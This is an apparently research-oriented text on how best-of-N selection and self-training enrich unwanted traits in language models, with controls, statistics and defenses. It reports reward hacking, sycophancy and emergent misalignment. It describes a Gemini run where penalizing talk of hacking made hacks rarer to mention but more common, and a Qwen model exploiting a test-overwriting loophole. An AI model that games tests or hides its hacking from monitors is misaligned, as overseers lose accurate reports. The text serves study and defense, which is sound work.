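Trying a student from another model family helps separate the effects of readable reasoning from those of hidden traces, but it isn't decisive. The hacking data affected several OpenAI models, which suggests that readable reasoning contributed. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which had written the data, so hidden traces may also have contributed there. Because ordinary text can sometimes carry hidden signals between families, an effect on another model doesn't prove that a reader could have found the cause.

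Rewriting the examples can also test for hidden traces. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal, whereas readable reasoning should survive a paraphrase that keeps its meaning. The paraphrasing model must not have the trait, because other experiments show that a biased model can pass on its bias by paraphrasing innocent text.

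One pipeline can also combine several routes. In the experiment with French and female names, Dubiński and colleagues kept only the half of the number sequences that were most characteristic of the teacher. The teacher's traces were already in the numbers, and this selection probably strengthened them. Training another student on a random half would measure how much. The same comparison is useful when a developer keeps only a teacher's correct answers. If a student trained on a random sample of the teacher's answers shows the trait just as strongly, selection didn't cause it, and a different selection rule is unlikely to remove it.

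## Testing whether selection caused a change

When a trait becomes more common after a cycle of sampling, selection and training, selection is only one possible cause. Training on a model's own outputs can change the model even if nobody selects among them, and noisy measurement can make a trait seem to change when it hasn't. An auditor needs to know how common the trait would have been if the same pipeline had used randomly chosen samples for training.

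The Price equation alone doesn't show whether selection caused a change. In the earlier example, dense notation rose from 36% of the generator's solutions to 50% of the trained model's, and the equation assigned +24 points to selection and −10 to transmission. If another copy of the generator, trained on randomly chosen solutions, used dense notation 45% of the time, then 9 points of the 14-point rise would have happened without selection, and selection would have caused only 5.

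### The controls

| Control | Rival explanation it tests | What to expect if selection is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the original model again | Noise | Repeated measurements differ much less than the two models do |
| Train on one random output per prompt (N = 1) | Training on the generator's own outputs | The trait rises less than with selection |
| Train on greedy outputs, always taking the likeliest next token | The same | The same, but decoding also differs |
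| Train on random outputs, matched in number and prompts | Amount of data and mix of prompts | The trait rises less than with selection |
| Vary N | Anything unrelated to selection strength | The trait moves with the gain in quality |
| Plot the trait against the score | Scores unrelated to the trait | The curve slopes |
| Swap the source of the outputs | Something particular to one generator's text | The shift follows each source's own slope |

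The N = 1 control matters because training on unselected outputs can have large effects. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-Instruct on one of its own programs for each of about 10,000 problems, removing only empty answers and one-line stubs. Its success rate on a programming benchmark rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. Performance improved even when the researchers sampled outputs so randomly that about 62% contained no usable code.

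Training on unselected outputs can also make a model worse. In *daVinci-Agency* (2026), a model averaged 0.405 across several benchmarks before training. It averaged 0.421 after training on 1,181 filtered examples and 0.205 after training on 1,181 unfiltered ones. Filtering appears to add 0.016 if the filtered model is compared with the original, but 0.216 if it is compared with the model trained on unfiltered examples.

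Greedy outputs are a less exact control than random ones. If a generator uses dense notation 36% of the time and plain notation 64% at a single step, greedy decoding always produces plain notation. The training data then contains no dense notation, even though nobody selected against it.

A random control should contain as many examples as the selected set. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tested a filter that removed 244 of 1,000 training examples because they seemed likely to cause misalignment. The filter worked better than deleting 244 examples at random on two models, but worse on GPT-4.1.

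The control should also use the same prompts in the same proportions, since rejection sampling keeps more answers from easy prompts. If the selected set has five answers to a prompt, the control should have five random answers to it. The difference between models trained on the two sets measures the effect of selecting among answers to the same prompt. Comparing the control model with one trained on equally many random answers to every prompt measures the effect of keeping more answers from some prompts than others.

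*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows why the prompts matter. Its control datasets used the same prompts as the harmful datasets, except for one dataset of secure code. Training on that dataset shifted one model's misalignment score by 0.275, while no other control produced a shift above 0.090.

An auditor can increase the contrast by also training on the worst outputs. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) does this with sets of equal size. If good outputs have a trait more often than bad ones, the worst outputs should have it less often than random ones.

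Varying N while keeping the dataset the same size tests whether the trait responds to selection strength, as does varying the judge's accuracy. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) reports that performance on new coding tasks improved roughly in proportion to the share of correct programs in the training data, as that share rose from 25% to 100%. If selection increases a trait at a fixed rate, the trait should also rise in the training data in proportion to the share of correct programs.

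### Swapping the source

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) used an accurate judge throughout and varied the source of the outputs. They used an answer key to select correct solutions from either Qwen3-8B or a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and trained separate copies of Qwen3-8B on similar numbers of solutions from each source. Accuracy on competition problems rose by 1.8 points with Qwen3-8B's own solutions and by 13 to 16 points with the larger model's.

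Answer length changed too. Even with a limit of 8,192 tokens, 36% to 46% of answers from the larger model's students hit the limit, compared with 4% to 15% for models trained on Qwen's own answers. The answer key was the same, so the extra length came from the larger model's verbose style.

The effect of the training data's source can depend on the filter, so the best design tests every source with every filter. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) compares Qwen3-32B trained on its own outputs with the same model trained on GPT-4.1's. With one filter based on wording, both versions gave misaligned answers to trigger prompts about 12% of the time. With another filter, the rates were 2.3% for the version trained on Qwen's own outputs and 11.5% for the version trained on GPT-4.1's.

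### A worked case: consistency training

*Consistency training* teaches a model to respond similarly across related prompts or repeated samples, usually without correct answers to learn from. Africa and Mani tested seven such methods on seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They first trained the models to show one of four faults:

- reward hacking, such as writing programs that only handle the test cases;
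- emergent misalignment, here harmful answers on many subjects after training on risky financial advice;
- sycophancy, here agreeing with a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem;
- spurious correlation, here judging a restaurant review as positive because it mentions ambiance.

The average rates of these faults were 76%, 18%, 78% and 40%. The researchers then used each label-generation method to build a training set from the faulty model's answers to new prompts, fine-tuned the model on it, and measured the fault again. They report 602 runs, but their tables add up to 682. In the text, they appear to count 80 runs for two methods combined, while the tables list 80 for each.

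Only two of the seven methods choose among several answers to one prompt. Self-Confidence draws three answers and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability under the model. Diverse-Decoding produces three answers with different decoding procedures and keeps the one that a separate ranking model ranks highest. Outside the seven, Africa and Mani also tested greedy self-training, which has no selection, and rejection sampling with an external reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. The table gives the average change in each fault, in percentage points, for models of up to 20 billion parameters.

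| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy self-training | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 |
| *Choose among answers* | | | | |
| Self-Confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Diverse-Decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| External reward model | −6.2 | −0.5 | +1.7 | +1.5 |
| *Do not choose among answers* | | | | |
| Multi-View (drops prompts with inconsistent answers) | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
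| Self-Refinement (rewrites a draft) | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-Rewarding (puts a score before the answer) | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| ACT (matches internal activity with and without a biasing cue) | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |
| BCT (matches answers with and without the cue) | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |

Across the seven methods, emergent misalignment fell in 72% of runs and reward hacking in 63%. Spurious correlation fell in 50%, the rate expected by chance, and sycophancy in only 25%.

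ACT and BCT had the largest effects on reward hacking and emergent misalignment, but they may also have damaged the models. Average scores on MMLU, a four-choice knowledge test, were 28% and 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The damage is uncertain because the paper's averages by method conflict with its averages by model. Even so, an auditor should always check whether a fault became rarer because the model became less capable.

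### How much did selection contribute?

Africa and Mani attribute most of the changes to *distribution shift*, a difference between the training examples as a whole and what the model normally writes, whether or not the examples were selected by score.

Their best evidence is the curve of fault rate against score. For reward hacking in the 70-billion-parameter Instruct model, the rate ranged only from 47% to 56% across ten score groups. The rate among selected answers is a weighted average of the groups' rates, so favoring some groups over others would shift it by less than 9 points. Reward hacking rose by an average of 23 points in the runs with 70-billion-parameter models. Selection among answers can't explain a change that large unless training greatly magnified a small shift in the data.

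The curves are less informative about sycophancy because its changes were smaller. Most curves varied by less than 10 points. If a fault rises steadily by 10 points from the lowest-scoring tenth of answers to the highest, choosing the best of three answers adds about 2.8 points. Self-Confidence, which chooses among three, raised sycophancy by an average of 4.2 points. A curve that varies by just under 10 points, and so counts as flat, could therefore account for much of the rise.

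Africa and Mani also varied N from 1 to 16 for reward hacking on one 8-billion-parameter model. With Self-Confidence, the reported change was −17.1% at N = 1, −19.5% at N = 4 and −9.8% at N = 16. They conclude that N = 1 does about as well as larger values, so selection adds little.

This experiment was probably too small to support that conclusion. The starting rate was 22.78%, or 41 out of 180, and nearly all the reported changes are multiples of 1/41, so they appear to be relative changes from a starting count of 41 hacks in about 180 answers. If so, the model hacked 34 times after training with N = 1 and 37 times with N = 16. All fifteen results, across three methods, fall between 32 and 45 hacks, which is no more variation than chance would produce.

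Greedy self-training provides better evidence. It reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points, about as much as rejection sampling with the reward model, so selection was not necessary for a reduction of that size. Diverse-Decoding reduced it by 28.9 points more than greedy self-training did on the same models and seeds (the random starting points of the runs). Its ranking model or its unusual mix of decoding procedures may have caused the difference. Training on an answer chosen at random from the same three would separate these explanations, but Africa and Mani don't report such a run.

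Changing the source of the training answers also affected reward hacking. The reduction in hacking grew from 19.5% to 39.0% when half the answers came from another 8-billion-parameter model, but shrank from 24.9% to 2.4% when half came from a 70-billion-parameter model. This supports distribution shift, but the two starting figures differ by 5.4 points even though they should come from the same condition. The other models may also have hacked more or less often than the original, so the swap may have changed the number of hacks among the answers as well as their style.

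### The evidence on sycophancy

Sycophancy is the fault that selection most plausibly increased. Greedy self-training left it almost unchanged on average, but Self-Confidence and the external reward model raised it. With the reward model, sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, which would be very unlikely if rises and falls were equally common (p = 0.0004).

That test compares the reward model with no change, but the relevant comparison is with training without selection. Under greedy self-training, sycophancy fell in 6 of 20 runs. A gap at least as large as 2 runs versus 6 would arise by chance about 24% of the time. In paired comparisons, Self-Confidence raised sycophancy by 6.7 points more than greedy self-training (p = 0.062) and Multi-View by 7.2 points more (p = 0.042). Multi-View selects prompts, not answers, and its result is barely significant even before correcting for testing several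 methods.

Other details also weaken the case for selection:

- Self-Confidence sampled its answers at a temperature of 0.7, so it differed from greedy self-training in decoding as well as selection.
- Diverse-Decoding selected answers too, but sycophancy fell slightly on average.
- Self-Refinement and Self-Rewarding raised sycophancy more than any method that chose among answers, so something else can raise it.
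- Most of the average rise came from one model. Across the five label-generating methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. The average over all five models was 4.1, so the other four must have averaged close to zero. Some of them may already have been too sycophantic to rise much.

Africa and Mani suggest that self-training weakens faults that take many forms and preserves those that take a consistent form. Their sycophantic models followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, whereas reward hacks varied widely. The training answers of an 8-billion-parameter model also differed from those of a 70-billion-parameter model about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This difference fits the explanation, although the comparison is between two models, not repeated samples from one.

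### What the study shows about accurate judges

The study shows that a cycle of sampling, selection and training can change a fault substantially even when selection doesn't cause most of the change. This also applies when the judge is accurate, because the effects of training a model on its own outputs don't depend on how well a judge would have scored those outputs.

The study can't show how much more common an accurate judge makes a trait, because its scores came from the model's own confidence, a ranking model and a reward model, none of which checked answers against the truth. Scoring with an answer key could produce quite different curves, because it would reject every sycophantic answer on this test.

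The faults were also artificial. About 20 training examples produced the sycophancy, and a fault that arises in ordinary training may be either more stable or less stable. The results for the largest models are tentative because the ten runs for each fault used only two models and one seed. Reward hacking rose in all of those runs, but it usually fell in smaller models.

### What a flat curve means for a pipeline

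When the curve is flat and a system returns its best-of-N answer directly to users, the operator can raise N without making the trait more common. If the operator trains on the selected answers, the trait may still spread through transmission. A different judge or a smaller N is unlikely to prevent this, so the operator should look at the training method and the source of the data instead.

The curve has to be flat within prompts, for the current generator and judge, and among the very highest-scoring outputs if N is large. A fixed standard for flatness, such as a difference of less than 10 points, is too loose for a rare trait. A trait with an average rate of 5% could rise from 1% in the lowest-scoring tenth of outputs to 10% in the highest-scoring tenth. That 9-point difference meets the standard, even though the trait is twice as common in the top tenth as it is on average.

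### When a null result is too weak

Suppose the trait appears in 5% of outputs without selection, and the operator wants to detect a rise to 7%. For an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent outputs needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93] / 0.02² ≈ 2,200.

Detecting the same difference between the highest-scoring tenth of outputs and the rest takes about 14,000 outputs in total, because only a tenth of them fall in the top group.

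Repeated answers to the same prompt add less information than answers to new prompts. Xu and colleagues asked models 50 harmful questions four times each and found that this repetition multiplied the variance by 1.8 to 2.8. With the same repetition, the test would need roughly 4,000 to 6,200 outputs per group instead of 2,200.

Small tests can produce false alarms as well as false reassurance. With ten questions, Xu and colleagues saw refusals of harmful requests fall by 10 points after self-training. With 50 questions, they tested the stored models three times and found changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points for one training method. The second result was statistically significant, even though the models had not changed between tests.

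Testing more outputs can't make up for too few training runs. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) compared training on data chosen by an automatic checker with training on data chosen by the model itself. In the first run, the checker's data led to 102 successes out of 160, compared with 69 for the model's data (p = 0.000002). Across eight new training seeds, the checker's data did clearly better in two, the model's data did better in one, and the other five showed no detectable difference. The first p-value accounted for variation among test cases but not among training runs.

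Africa and Mani's 20-run comparisons have the same limitation. For Self-Confidence, changes in sycophancy had a standard deviation of 12 points across models and seeds. With that spread, 20 unpaired runs per condition can reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Comparing runs that share a model and seed can lower this threshold, but sycophancy could still rise by several points without the result being significant.

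An operator should report the largest increase consistent with the data, not just that a test found no significant difference. Suppose 10 of 200 outputs have the trait without selection, and 10 of another 200 have it with selection. The measured difference is zero, but the 95% confidence interval extends about 4 points either way, so the true rate could have risen from 5% to about 9%.

Even a rise from 5% to 7% can matter if the cycle repeats. It multiplies the odds of the trait by 1.43. If every round multiplied the odds by the same amount, the trait would appear in 65% of outputs after ten rounds.

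## Defenses that change the judge or the selection rule

If selection is spreading an unwanted trait, an operator can correct the judge's errors, select less strongly, or have the judge score the trait as well as quality. Only the last option requires measuring the trait at every selection, but it usually reduces quality the least.

### Correcting the judge's errors

Judging the same quality more accurately does not change the slope b, because b is a property of the generator. As shown earlier, correcting the judge removes the rise in the trait caused by the judge's bias but adds b times the extra gain in quality, so the trait can still become more common.

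The operator can avoid this problem by reducing N at the same time. In the earlier example, the biased judge raised correctness by 20 percentage points and dense notation by 18. An accurate judge choosing between two solutions raises correctness by 24 points and dense notation by 10, so it does better on both.

### Selecting less strongly

There are several ways to weaken selection:

- **Smaller N.** The system draws fewer candidates.
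- **Soft best-of-N.** The system draws N candidates and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(score/λ). A larger λ makes the choice more random.
- **Quantilizer.** The system picks at random from the top fraction q of the generator's outputs, such as the top 10%.
- **KL penalty.** In reinforcement learning, the developer raises β, the penalty for moving away from the original model.

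If the trait is linear in quality, the fixed-slope result applies to all four, so each gives up the same amount of correctness for a given reduction in the trait. Reducing dense notation by one point lowers correctness by 2.5 points if the slope is 0.4, and by 20 points if it is 0.05. Training can depart from this rate, since a weak KL penalty hardly restrained the choice of format in the *Echo Chamber* experiments.

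The methods do differ when the relation between the trait and quality is nonlinear. The table uses the earlier trait, which appears in 50% of the top tenth of outputs and 10% of the rest, and assumes quality is normally distributed. It compares three methods that each raise quality by 1.03 standard deviations.

| Method | Largest weight on any output | Share with the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, top 36.5% | 2.7 | 21% |
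| Best-of-4 | 4 | 24% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.97 SD | no limit | 26% |

The quantilizer does best here because it favors the very best outputs least. It would do worse if the trait were concentrated among moderately good outputs.

A quantilizer also limits how common unmeasured traits can become. It makes any output at most 1/q times as likely as it was before selection, so a trait that appears in 1% of outputs can appear in at most 10% of those picked from the top tenth. This limit holds whatever the judge scores, so weaker selection is useful against traits that an operator can't detect, such as hidden motives.

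Some methods that appear to weaken selection change which of two equally good outputs wins. Ichihara and colleagues study *regularized best-of-N*, which subtracts a penalty from each candidate's score. In one version, the penalty is β times the negative logarithm of the candidate's probability under the generator. Each additional token multiplies that probability by a factor below one, so long answers tend to have low probabilities, and the rule favors short answers even if the judge is accurate. Another version penalizes candidates that differ from the rest of the batch, which favors traits that are already common.

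These penalties are meant for flawed reward models. Ichihara and colleagues show that a randomized form of the first rule gives the best worst-case result over a limited set of scoring errors. An accurate judge makes no such errors, so the penalty lowers quality and the guarantee has no benefit. They also propose a simpler version that adjusts the score for length, which performed as well as or better than earlier methods in their experiments. Unlike the other versions, it scores a specific trait.

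### Subtracting the trait from the score

An operator who can measure a trait can select for quality while keeping the trait's average fixed. Let the score be S = Q − cT. Selection on S leaves the average of T unchanged if T has no slope on S, which requires

Cov(S, T) = Cov(Q, T) − c Var(T) = 0, so c = Cov(Q, T) / Var(T).

The coefficient c is the slope of quality on the trait, whereas b is the slope of the trait on quality. The operator should estimate both within prompts.

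To find the cost, suppose Q and T are jointly normal with correlation ρ, and write σ_Q for the standard deviation of quality. With this value of c,

Var(S) = Cov(Q, S) = σ_Q²(1 − ρ²).

The slope of quality on S is therefore 1, so quality rises by exactly as much as S does. Best-of-N raises S by m(N) of its standard deviations, which gives

gain in quality = σ_Q × √(1 − ρ²) × m(N).

Selecting on quality alone gains σ_Q × m(N). The adjusted score therefore keeps √(1 − ρ²) of that gain, which is 95% when the correlation ρ is 0.3, 80% when it is 0.6 and 44% when it is 0.9.

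Consider again the generator whose answers average 400 words with a standard deviation of 100, and whose length has a correlation of 0.3 with quality:

| Method | Gain in quality | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 on quality | 1.77 SD | 453 words |
| Best-of-3 on quality | 0.85 SD | 425 words |
| Best-of-16, about half the penalty | 1.74 SD | 426 words |
| Best-of-16, full penalty | 1.69 SD | 400 words |

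Halving the growth in length by reducing N loses half the quality gain, while halving it with a length penalty loses only about 1% of it. Small penalties lose little quality because many candidates are almost as good as the best one, and some of them are shorter. With the full penalty, the operator can recover the lost quality by drawing 20 candidates instead of 16.

Holding the averages of more traits fixed leaves a smaller gain in quality. If R² is the share of the variation in quality that all the traits together predict, √(1 − R²) of the gain remains. With three traits that are uncorrelated with each other and each have a correlation of 0.3 with quality, 85% of the gain remains. With ten such traits, 32% remains. An operator should therefore adjust only for traits that matter.

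### The same adjustment in breeding and genetic programming

Animal breeders use a *restricted selection index*, which combines several measurements into one score, weighted so that selection leaves a particular trait unchanged. Nguyen, Martínez-Álvaro and colleagues (2026), in *Optimisation of selection for methane mitigation*, applied a closely related method to data from 359 beef cattle. Cattle that produce less methane also tend to grow more slowly. The researchers estimated that breeding from the 10% of animals with the lowest genetic values for methane would cut methane by 21% per generation and daily growth by 10%.

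They then calculated *residual methane*, the part of an animal's genetic value for methane that growth and carcass weight don't predict. This is the score Q − cT with two traits. Selecting on it would cut methane by 15% without reducing growth or carcass weight. The genetic correlations imply an R² of about 0.41, so by the formula 77% of the original reduction would remain, a cut of about 16%. These are predictions from estimated breeding values, not results from a new generation, and the estimates are uncertain. The correlation between methane and growth was 0.58, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 1.

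Nguyen and colleagues also changed the evidence used to score the animals. Selecting on methane predicted from 43 genes of stomach microbes would cut methane by 18% and growth by 7%. They then chose 41 other microbial genes associated with both lower methane and faster growth. Selecting on these would cut methane by 14%, with no clear change in growth.

In 2008, Riccardo Poli and Nicholas McPhee introduced *covariant parsimony pressure* to prevent bloat in genetic programming. It subtracts c times a program's length from its score, where c is the covariance of length and score divided by the variance of length. The system recalculates c every generation because the link between length and score changes as the programs evolve.

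The earlier example of bloat shows why this works. Mutation produced equal numbers of programs with 22 and 18 instructions, and 60% of the longer ones but only 30% of the shorter ones kept their score. If keeping the score counts as 1 and losing it as 0, the covariance is 0.3 and the variance of length is 4, so c is 0.075. Relative to a program of 20 instructions, the longer programs lose 0.15 on average and the shorter ones gain 0.15. Both groups then average 0.45, so selection in proportion to score no longer favors either length. (Adding the same constant to every score avoids negative values without changing this.)

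### Yes-or-no traits and passing answers

The penalty c doesn't work as intended in best-of-N when the trait is yes-or-no and the judge is pass-or-fail. In the running example, c is 0.42, but any penalty between 0 and 1 gives the same order: correct plain solutions, then correct dense ones, then wrong ones. Best-of-N uses only this order, so with ten draws the share of dense notation falls to 17%, as it did with the earlier judge of total value, instead of staying at 36%.

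One defense is to select separately among outputs with and without the trait. For each request, the system chooses to return a dense solution with 36% probability and a plain one otherwise, then picks the best candidate of that kind. This keeps the trait at its original frequency regardless of how it relates to quality. But the system sometimes returns a wrong plain solution when a correct dense one was available. With ten draws it is right 87% of the time, and it needs 27 draws to match the 99.4% accuracy of ordinary best-of-10.

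Changing only how the system breaks ties has a smaller downside because it doesn't reduce correctness. If the system picks a dense solution a quarter of the time when both dense and non-dense correct solutions are available, the overall share of dense solutions stays at 36%.

| Method, with ten draws | Correct | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| Random ties | 99.4% | 60% |
| Score Q − cT | 99.4% | 17% |
| Separate selection for dense and plain | 87% | 36% |
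| Ties go to dense a quarter of the time | 99.4% | 36% |

In this example, tie-breaking can hold the share of dense solutions at 36% only with five or more draws, because with fewer, the only correct solution is too often dense.

Training data can be rebalanced by discarding some correct examples. Suppose 240 dense and 160 plain solutions match the answer key. Keeping all the plain ones and a random 90 of the dense ones restores the dense share to 36% and leaves 250 correct examples.

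For a trait measured on a scale, such as length, the operator can rank each answer's quality among answers of similar length and return the one with the highest rank. Answers of every length are then equally likely to rank highly, so the returned answers have about the same mix of lengths as the answers the generator produces. This works even when the relation between length and quality is curved.

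### Counting the trait during training

In reinforcement learning, the initial change in a trait depends on its covariance with the reward, as shown earlier. Using Q − cT as the reward makes that covariance zero at the start. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) supports this reasoning with a small simulated model trained by GRPO on a reward that depended only on quality. Traits positively correlated with the reward became more common, negatively correlated ones became rarer, and both changes closely matched the Price equation.

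The developer has to update c during training. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, c for code would start at 0.33 and fall to −0.08 by step 150. Keeping the average fixed would then require a small bonus for code, and the original penalty would reduce code use more than intended. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. A developer could use such measurements to check whether the reward is the right thing to change.

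A stricter approach is to give no reward to any output with the trait. Shao and colleagues tested this by rewarding only correct answers that did not contain the word "python". Qwen2.5-Math-7B still became more accurate, although code had helped the original model. This agrees with the earlier finding that its prose answers improved greatly during training.

The strict reward makes successes rarer at first. Based on the original model's results on the 500 test problems, about 10% of its answers would earn the reward, compared with 49% when only correctness counts. A developer may therefore need more samples per prompt so that GRPO has successes to compare with failures.

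Shao and colleagues also excluded code while using rewards that did not measure correctness. A reward for putting the answer in a box then no longer improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which suggests that its benefit had come from encouraging code. OLMo2-7B-SFT was correct less often when it used code. The box reward alone made it less accurate, but it gained 8.9 points when the reward also excluded code. With a reward for matching wrong labels, excluding code turned a loss into a gain of 5.5 points.

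Checking for the word "python" is a crude test because a model could write the same program without that word. If the model does this, training will reward it, so the developer should also check for code in another way.

### When the measurement misses part of the trait

Adjusting for an imperfect measurement leaves part of the problem. Suppose the operator measures M instead of the true trait T, and the errors are unrelated to quality among outputs with the same T. If M and T have correlation r, choosing c so that the score is uncorrelated with M leaves a fraction 1 − r² of the original covariance between quality and T.

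The earlier classifier, which detects 90% of dense solutions and wrongly flags 5% of plain ones, has an r² of about 0.73 in the running example, so 27% of the covariance remains. The operator can remove the rest by estimating r from a sample that people have checked and dividing c by r². The score then has no correlation with the true trait, but it correlates negatively with the classifier's output.

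Livestock breeders have the same problem with *residual feed intake*, which is how much more or less an animal eats than its growth and body composition predict. They select for low values to get animals that need less feed without growing more slowly. The usual calculation removes the observed correlation between residual feed intake and growth. But observed growth reflects both genes and environment, and animals pass on only their genes. Removing the observed correlation can therefore leave a genetic one, as *Genetic parameters for body weight and different definitions of residual feed intake* (Mebratie, Madsen and colleagues, 2019) explains.

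Shirali, Varley and Jensen (2018), in *Bayesian estimation of direct and correlated responses to selection*, measured the difference in pigs. The usual version had an observed correlation of zero with growth but a genetic correlation of 0.35. Selecting the best tenth of animals on it would reduce the genetic value for growth by 0.035 kg per day, about 3% of average growth. A version that removed the genetic correlation left growth essentially unchanged but saved less feed, 0.15 kg per day instead of 0.23.

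The problem is sometimes smaller. Other pig studies cited by Shirali and colleagues found genetic correlations with growth between −0.07 and 0.20. In Mebratie and colleagues' study of chickens, the two versions differed significantly at an older age but not six days earlier.

When a developer trains on selected outputs, what the new model learns is the equivalent of the genetic value. Balancing the visible trait in the training data may not balance it in the trained model, so the developer should measure the trained model's outputs and adjust the selection if the trait has shifted.

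### When a penalty hides the trait

Selection can also make a measurement less reliable. Suppose the operator keeps only correct solutions that the classifier labels as plain. About 14% of these are dense solutions that the classifier mislabeled. A model trained on this set may learn the kinds of dense notation that the classifier mislabels, so later measurements with the same classifier would understate how common dense notation is.

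Google reported a similar effect in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

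If signs of hacking in the solutions are proportional to the number of hacks, there were about 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, and openly mentioned ones would have fallen from 89 to 80. Someone who monitored only the wording would have concluded that hacking had become rarer.

Google attributes the change in wording to the penalty because such terms stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, and the judge was inaccurate because it could reward hacks. But an accurate judge of answers would not prevent the same concealment if a developer also penalized the model for what it writes about a trait.

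Developers can reduce this risk by penalizing the trait itself where possible, such as a shortcut in the finished program, instead of the model's description of it. They should also keep a second measurement that plays no part in scoring or selection, such as having people regularly review randomly chosen outputs. If the penalized measurement falls but the second doesn't, the model has probably learned to avoid detection.

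## Defenses that change the generator

An operator can also change the generator and leave the judge and selection rule alone. This can lower the trait's base rate (its share of outputs before selection), reduce how steeply it rises with quality, or limit how much of it passes to the trained model. Most of these defenses require someone to name the trait in advance, but several don't need a detector that labels each output.

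### Lowering the base rate

A low starting rate delays a trait's enrichment but does not stop it. Suppose a trait appears in 0.1% of outputs and each round of selection and training triples its odds. The odds start at 1 to 999 and reach 27 to 999 after three rounds, so the trait appears in 2.6% of outputs. After three more rounds it appears in 42%. If each round multiplies the odds by R, cutting the starting rate tenfold delays enrichment by about log 10 / log R rounds, which is about two when R is 3 and nine when R is 1.3.

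A low rate of the trait among the generator's samples gives lasting protection to a system that returns its best-of-N answer and never trains on it. If 0.1% of samples have the trait and N = 16, at most 1.6% of returned answers can have it, however closely the trait correlates with quality.

A rare trait can become dominant within a single reinforcement learning run. Aria Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that gave full reward to any program that overwrote the function testing it. Before training, the model used the loophole, or tried to, in 0.09% of answers. After 200 steps, it used the loophole in 79%, a roughly 4,000-fold increase in the odds. An accurate judge would have rejected those programs. But a rare trait can also spread when an answer key determines the reward, as when the larger model in *Echo Chamber* shifted towards prose, its least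 common format.

The most thorough way to lower a base rate is to change the pretraining data. The developer finds the documents that show the trait, removes or rewrites them, and trains a new model on the result. Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence that narrowing the data need not reduce accuracy. They pretrained 150-million-parameter models on one, two, four or eight copies of TinyGSM, the dataset of short Python solutions. The model trained on eight copies gained the most from reinforcement learning and ended up the most accurate. But these small models did best with code, so removing it might have hurt them. Few operators can afford a new pretraining run, and the developer has to recognize the trait throughout a very large collection of text.

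Alignment training before selection takes fewer resources. The developer fine-tunes the generator on examples of good behavior, then measures how often the trait remains. The developer has to choose the prompts for that measurement carefully, as *Conditional misalignment* shows. The paper fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it misaligned on many subjects, and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. Misaligned answers almost disappeared on standard questions. When a system prompt asked for answers formatted as Python strings, they appeared 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often. If selection on coding prompts tripled the odds of misalignment in each of three rounds, a rate of 0.41% would become 10%, but a developer who had measured 0.04% on standard questions would expect 1.1%.

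Mixing good data with bad can hide a trait in the same way. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on standard questions, but 22% of the time with the coding prompt. An operator should therefore measure the base rate on the prompts the pipeline will use. Other kinds of prior training may not help at all. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on synthetic documents does not protect a model against the misalignment that reward hacking causes.

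The defense that takes the least effort is a sampling prompt that discourages the trait. The operator adds an instruction such as "explain each step in plain prose", samples with and without it, and compares both the trait and the share of correct answers. If the instruction lowers dense notation from 36% to 10% of samples and leaves the pass ratio at 2.67, the dense share of accepted solutions falls from 60% to 23%. Accuracy should suffer only if the notation helps to produce correct answers.

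Such instructions can also fail. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a small Gemma model on answers that praised the user, which made it sycophantic. They then tried seven instructions warning that the user might be wrong, and even the best reduced sycophancy only slightly. The model had already learned the trait, so an instruction might do more if the operator used it from the first round.

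### Supplying good outputs without the trait

The slope is zero when good outputs have the trait as often as bad ones. In the running example, 240 of the 400 correct solutions are dense, compared with 120 of the 600 wrong ones. Adding 800 correct plain solutions lowers the dense share among correct solutions to 240 in 1,200, or 20%, the same as among wrong ones. Keeping only correct solutions then leaves the share of dense notation at 20%. An operator who only wants to keep the dense share of accepted solutions at the original 36% needs to add about 267 correct plain solutions.

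Adding bad outputs with the trait would not work as well. With 600 more wrong dense solutions, 60% of the wrong solutions would be dense and the slope would again be zero, but 60% of the accepted solutions would still be dense.

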